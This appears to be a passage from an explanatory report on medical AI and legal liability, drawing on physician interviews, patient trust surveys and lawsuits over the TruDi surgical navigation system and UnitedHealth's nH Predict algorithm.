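*Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (Stroud, Curtis and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews from early 2022 with 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors in one American health system. The doctors discussed hypothetical tools, such as one that identifies patients at risk of suicide. They were optimistic about AI in the long run, but the near-term risks they named included legal liability, AI misguiding their judgement and AI harming patients. The interviews are evidence that doctors worry about liability, but they don't show whether the worry changes what doctors do. Only 42 of the 143 doctors contacted took part, and they may have had stronger opinions than the rest.

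Two family doctors described habits that could affect liability. One liked to show patients what the computer had found, so they would see "it's not just me telling them". The other complained about alarms and warnings in existing software "that I just quickly click through to get them out of my face". Dismissing a warning this way overrides the software, though the doctor may hardly notice, and a patient's lawyer could later present it as a decision to ignore the machine.

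Patients' answers about what they want vary. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,185 American adults in mid-2024. Participants read six medical scenarios in which a recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor with a risk calculator (a simple formula based on facts such as age and smoking) or a doctor with an AI. They rated how much they trusted the recommendation and how likely they were to act on it. The table gives the odds of a favourable answer rather than an unfavourable one, compared with the odds for a doctor with a calculator.

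| | Doctor alone | Doctor with risk calculator | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting the recommendation | 1.35 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Intending to act on it | 0.88 (could be chance) | 1 | 0.84 |

People trusted the doctor alone most, but they were most likely to act on advice from a doctor with a calculator, and they most often preferred that arrangement. Using an AI greatly reduced trust in the doctor but had a much smaller effect on whether people intended to act on the advice. If 70% of people with an opinion trusted a doctor who used a calculator, the reported ratios imply that about 76% would trust the doctor alone and 58% would trust the doctor with an AI. If 70% intended to act on advice from the doctor with a calculator, about 66% would intend to do so when the doctor used an AI. A survey of trust alone would have exaggerated how many patients might reject the advice.

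The survey may also have steered people towards the calculator. Before the scenarios, participants read that risk calculators "can easily explain" their predictions and that AI "cannot always explain" its own. The doctor and the tool never disagreed in the scenarios, so the results show what patients think of a doctor who uses AI, but not whom they would believe in a conflict.

Patients care a lot about whether a doctor can override AI. HealthDay's *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (2026) describes a West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 American adults, in which 56% were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change them. Only 9% wanted AI to make medical decisions that no doctor reviewed. For reading medical images, 53% accepted an AI whose decisions a doctor could override and 52% accepted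 a doctor who had some help from AI, so people seem to care more about whether a doctor can step in than about who reads the image first.

In a separate survey of 1,007 clinicians, 36% of doctors thought that most of their patients would be comfortable with such an arrangement. The 20-point gap that HealthDay reports between doctors and patients compares two different measures, the share of doctors who think most of their patients would be comfortable and the share of patients who would be. A doctor who guessed that 45% of patients were comfortable would have answered no, despite being only 11 points off. The doctors seem too pessimistic, but the size of their error is unknown.

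### Disputes that reach a court

Few disputes of this kind produce a public verdict, because most malpractice claims are dropped, dismissed or settled before trial. In the best-documented recent cases, the two sides still dispute whether AI contributed to the harm. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) describes two lawsuits in Texas over TruDi, a navigation system that shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The company Acclarent announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. Two patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, say that they had strokes after surgeons using TruDi injured a carotid artery, and that the AI contributed. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its owner told Reuters that no credible evidence shows a link.

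Ralph faced a real version of the question that Nguyen's mock jurors answered. Before suing, she asked a court to make Acclarent answer questions under oath. According to the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (2024), she wanted to find out whether the surgeon, the doctor who monitored her nervous system during the operation, or the device and its AI was at fault. HarrisMartin's *Texas Appeals Court Denies Petition for Pre-Suit Deposition in Device Case* reports that the court sided with Acclarent because she hadn't shown why the questioning was necessary. An injured patient may have to sue to learn what the AI did, which jurors in an experiment are told in the story.

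Ralph's lawsuit alleges that the system "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, so it concerns an expert who relied on a machine rather than one who overrode it. A surgeon who navigates by a display also has no separate verdict to compare with it, whereas a radiologist can read a scan without the AI. Fernihough's lawsuit puts more of the blame on the company. It alleges that the surgeon had warned the company about unresolved problems before it added the AI, though Reuters couldn't establish whether he had.

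Official reports don't show what the AI contributed either. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury involving TruDi before the AI was added, and has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since. The increase could come from the software, more operations or more people filing reports, and the agency warns against using such reports alone to assign blame.

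*عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة*, an article in the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, covers two later rulings, neither of which decided who was at fault. On 21 September 2026, a Texas appeals court rejected a petition from Acclarent over the disclosure of redacted parts of documents in a TruDi lawsuit. On 9 March 2026, a federal court in Minnesota partly granted a request for the insurer UnitedHealth to hand over documents. The plaintiffs say the company used an algorithm, nH Predict, in decisions to stop paying for care that patients still needed. They sought documents on how staff used the tool, how the company trained them and who supervised it. These documents could show how much freedom employees had to disagree with the algorithm.

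None of these cases involves a doctor who overrode an AI that turned out to be right, but that doesn't show that overriding is safe. If insurers expect real jurors to react as Bernstein's did, they have a strong reason to settle such claims before trial, so the cases in which an override looks worst may be the least likely to leave a public record.
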